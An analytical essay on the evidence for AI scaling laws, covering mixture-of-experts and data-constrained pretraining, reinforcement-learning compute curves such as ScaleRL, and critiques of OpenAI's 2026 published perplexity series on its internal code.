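A scaling law fitted to dense models does not account for the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model leaves unused on each token. The best public evidence on mixture-of-experts models comes from Marin's two runs at about 10^23 FLOP, which both came within 1 percent of their loss targets. One of the models has 129 billion parameters and stores 8 for each active one, while the other, Snowball, stores about 33 for each active one.

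Microsoft's base model MAI-Base-2 is about as sparse as Snowball but much larger. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. That is 14.6 million chip-hours, roughly ten times what Marin had set aside for its 535-billion-parameter run on the same kind of chip. If Microsoft and Marin used their chips equally efficiently, Microsoft's run used about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 200 times Snowball's total. Public forecasts therefore cover models this sparse, but only for runs that use far less compute.

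Large runs can also use up the supply of good text, so developers repeat some of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* with about 400 training runs, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. Even a run at both limits would have taken only 5 × 10^22 FLOP. They replaced the token count in the loss formula with an effective one:

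D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes (R = 3) are equivalent to training on 3.7U fresh tokens, so the repetition barely hurts the loss. Forty passes are equivalent to about 15U, and no amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16.4U. A law fitted to fresh text would therefore work well for a closed run with three or four passes but would be far too optimistic for one with forty. Outsiders usually don't know how many passes a closed run made.

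Developers also add synthetic text, written or rephrased by other models. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models using more than 100,000 GPU-hours in total, under 1 percent of the chip time for MAI-Base-2. Training on rephrased web text alone was no faster than training on natural text. Models trained on a mix of one part rephrased to two parts natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Because the effect is so large and depends on both the mixture and the budget, it is risky to apply a scaling law from one dataset to another. Delphi is somewhat reassuring because nearly a third of the Nemotron-CC text in its training mix is synthetic.

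Public evidence is better on training far past the compute-optimal number of tokens. Gadre and colleagues forecast the loss of a run with 640 tokens per parameter, which took about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Snowball, with 5,000 tokens per active parameter, used about 16 times as much compute. Loss seems to stay predictable under long training, although the OLMo result suggests that the benefit of lower loss may not persist after post-training.

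Most of these studies change one practice at a time, but a frontier run combines several, and they could interact. For example, a sparse model has more stored parameters to memorise repeated text, so the effective-token formula may need a different constant for it. Marin's models combine sparsity, some synthetic data and long training, so they are better evidence about frontier pretraining than several separate studies of small dense models.

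### Reinforcement learning and the o1 claim

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scaling laws for pretraining loss don't describe this stage, because its results depend on which answers the model produces.

OpenAI made the best-known scaling claim about reinforcement learning in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose smoothly with both the compute spent on reinforcement learning (train-time compute) and the compute spent on reasoning about each question (test-time compute). The charts had logarithmic compute axes with no numbers, so readers could see that accuracy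 went up but not whether a given gain took twice the compute or a hundred times as much.

Outsiders can now check part of the test-time claim on OpenAI's own models. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* announced two open-weight reasoning models trained partly with reinforcement learning. Users can set them to reason for a short, medium or long time, so anyone can plot accuracy against the number of tokens the model writes. But OpenAI released only the finished models, without versions saved during reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't reproduce the train-time curve.

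### A public test with 400,000 GPU-hours

The fullest public study of train-time scaling comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The group, which included researchers at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models mainly on mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on held-out problems of the same kind, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a later revision, gives the curve as

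R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. An ordinary power law would eventually predict a success rate above 100 percent, which this curve can't do.

Well past the midpoint, the formula simplifies to

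A − R ≈ (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

The distance to the ceiling then shrinks as a power law, just as reducible loss does in pretraining. Well before the midpoint, it becomes

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

In that early stretch, doubling the possible gain (A − R₀) and multiplying C_mid by 2^(1/B) leaves the curve unchanged. A team therefore can't find the ceiling from short runs, however many it does, and has to train until the curve bends.

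Separating a model's ceiling from how quickly the model approaches it also helped the group compare recipes. Many of the choices researchers argue about, such as how to average the loss over an answer or how to order the problems, mostly affected the speed. Other choices changed the ceiling. Calculating the scores of the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it reduced rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling, according to the survey, but slowed the early gains, so here too a short test can favour the wrong option.

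The group combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a dense 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest of the run. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours closely predicted results up to 45,000. Scores on AIME also rose steadily during training, so the improvement wasn't limited to problems like those in the training set.

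This is the first solid public support for OpenAI's train-time claim, and its graphs have numbers on the axes. It is still a much easier test than Delphi's, with extrapolation factors of 2 and just under 3, compared with about 300. If B is 1 and a model makes half its gain by 5,000 hours, it will have made 91 percent of the gain by 50,000 hours and 95 percent by 100,000. A prediction of no progress after 50,000 hours would therefore be off by only about 4 percent of the total gain. The success rate also depends on the estimated ceiling, which varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs.

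Like Ai2's forecasts of letter-format scores, this one needed data from the first part of the run, so it can't inform the decision to start. The survey describes the method as reliable extrapolation from early, cheap runs. "Early" is accurate, but 50,000 GPU-hours is expensive for a university. Forecasting a large model's curve from smaller models would be closer to what developers do in pretraining. Scout matched the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and then surpassed it, so the constants clearly change from one model to another, but two models are too few to show how.

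Steel advises looking for stages that might differ, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers is one. It works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since a set of attempts that all fail gives it nothing to reinforce. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 15 percent. At a 0.01 percent chance per attempt, it falls to 0.16 percent. A frontier model can learn from problems that an 8-billion-parameter model would practically never solve. Its curve may therefore rise later in ways that no small run would show.

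Frontier developers also train models on tasks that last for hours and involve software tools, which a set of mathematics problems doesn't represent. The scale isn't comparable either. If Microsoft used a tenth as much chip time for reinforcement learning as it did for pretraining MAI-Base-2, it would use about 15 times as many chip-hours as the longest ScaleRL run.

No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the 100,000-hour run. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), partly supported by a computing cluster at Carnegie Mellon University, studies the related question of how best to allocate the compute used to generate answers, but it does not confirm the long curve. In a useful replication, researchers would train several sizes of one open model family with a fixed recipe and publish the predicted curve for the largest model before training it.

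### OpenAI's perplexity measurements

Outsiders got a limited look at frontier pretraining in November 2026, when OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss, which he calls log-perplexity, of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is part of OpenAI's internal codebase, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI kept out of training. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its own progress.

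The table gives the main figures and their perplexity equivalents. Microsoft later added its own model, which it tested on the same text with OpenAI's permission.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
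| Range where Pachocki expects further major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, dropped steeply up to GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an unreleased internal model. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's own contributions.

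Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as evidence that pretraining still brings gains. That seems right if the measurements are sound. But the chart plots loss against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute, so a steep fall could come from much larger runs, better methods or both. Raschka would like to see training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

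The flat stretch is equally hard to interpret. It may not show that scaling failed, because OpenAI wasn't simply training larger and larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If that's right, a law that relates loss to compute wouldn't predict a lower loss for GPT-5. Epoch AI's Josh You thought that a hundredfold increase would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

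Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the floor for this text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is a 16 percent reduction if the floor is zero, but if the floor is 0.6, it removes almost half the reducible loss. With the exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula, which may not hold for OpenAI's code, the same fall is equivalent to

- 2.8 times the compute if the floor is 0,
- 13 times if it is 0.5,
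- 41 times if it is 0.6.

The series also doesn't show that anyone can forecast abilities from loss. Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after observing both, and he says it wasn't clear beforehand that the abilities would appear at those values. Mowshowitz asks how much of the match arises only because everything improves over time. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering this loss, so the series leaves out much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

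### Whether the shape of the curve is real

Mowshowitz also suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokenizer produced 5 percent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96 on the new scale. A later model that also scored 0.91 would predict the code better than GPT-4, but the chart would show the two as equal.

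An uncorrected change would therefore make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. OpenAI could settle the matter with the usual correction, converting the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

The held-out set is also small, which OpenAI admits, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose the average loss varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.3. A set of 100 files would then give an average accurate to about 0.03, and one of 10,000 files to about 0.003. Much of this error cancels when two models are tested on the same files, so it probably can't explain a fall of 0.15. It might explain differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between neighbouring models, and OpenAI's post doesn't give a margin of error for them.

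Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suggested on X that the shape of the graph might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it's possible. The choice of test text could create such an artefact, because loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text if OpenAI put more code into the training data of its recent models. Pachocki gives a similar reason for leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3: given what OpenAI trained them on, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. A second series on ordinary prose would show whether the fall in 2026 was general.

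Other objections concern what a low loss means. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of Transformers, if a model is correct and highly confident on a sufficiently long input, there must be another input on which it is wrong but the log-perplexity of its wrong prediction is close to zero. The paper confirms the effect in tests in which models, including Google's Gemma 3 4B, had to copy strings of zeros and ones.

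That is a good reason not to trust a model's confidence in its own answers. It is a weaker objection to OpenAI's series, which measures the probability each model assigned to existing code written by people or programs. A model that was confidently wrong about that code would score badly.

### Placing open models on the same scale

Microsoft has shown that another company's model can be placed on OpenAI's chart. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the Microsoft base model's figure of 0.819 was close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the two were directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. If this is the MAI-Base-2 model that Exame describes, it is also the only model on the chart whose training compute outsiders can reasonably estimate from published hardware figures.

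Outsiders can already compare open models on a scale of their own. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compares models' perplexity, correcting for differences in their tokenizers, and finds that Llama 4 Scout does substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters. But converting such scores into OpenAI's units would require a model that has been scored on both tests. The gpt-oss models are poor candidates because OpenAI released only post-trained versions, and post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text.

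MAI-Base-2 might link loss on public code to loss on OpenAI's code, because Microsoft plans to license the model's weights to trusted partners. A partner with the base version could measure its loss on public code and compare that with the losses of open models. But one shared model would match the two scales at only one point, so it wouldn't show whether a difference of 0.1 on public code corresponds to a difference of 0.1 on OpenAI's.

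OpenAI could solve this much more directly by running open models on its test text. At two operations per active parameter per token, even Marin's 535-billion-parameter model would need only about 5 × 10^16 FLOP to process a million tokens, less than a fiftieth of the compute used for the smallest Delphi training run. The Delphi models would be especially useful because they share one recipe and their compute is public. Their scores would give a curve of loss against compute on OpenAI's text, and outsiders could see how far below that curve GPT-4 and the later models lie.

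Outsiders would also need at least an approximate figure for each OpenAI model's training compute to distinguish gains from better methods from gains from larger runs. An independent evaluator with access to the test text could check that it hadn't leaked into training data, report the text's size and the margin of error, and repeat the measurements on code written after every model had finished training. Other developers would also need to take part. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic may be unable to publish comparable figures before 14 December because of restrictions following its stock-market listing.

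None of this would test claims about how reinforcement learning scales, because that training begins after the base model is finished. To make those claims easier to test, OpenAI could start by adding numbers to the compute axes of its 2024 charts.
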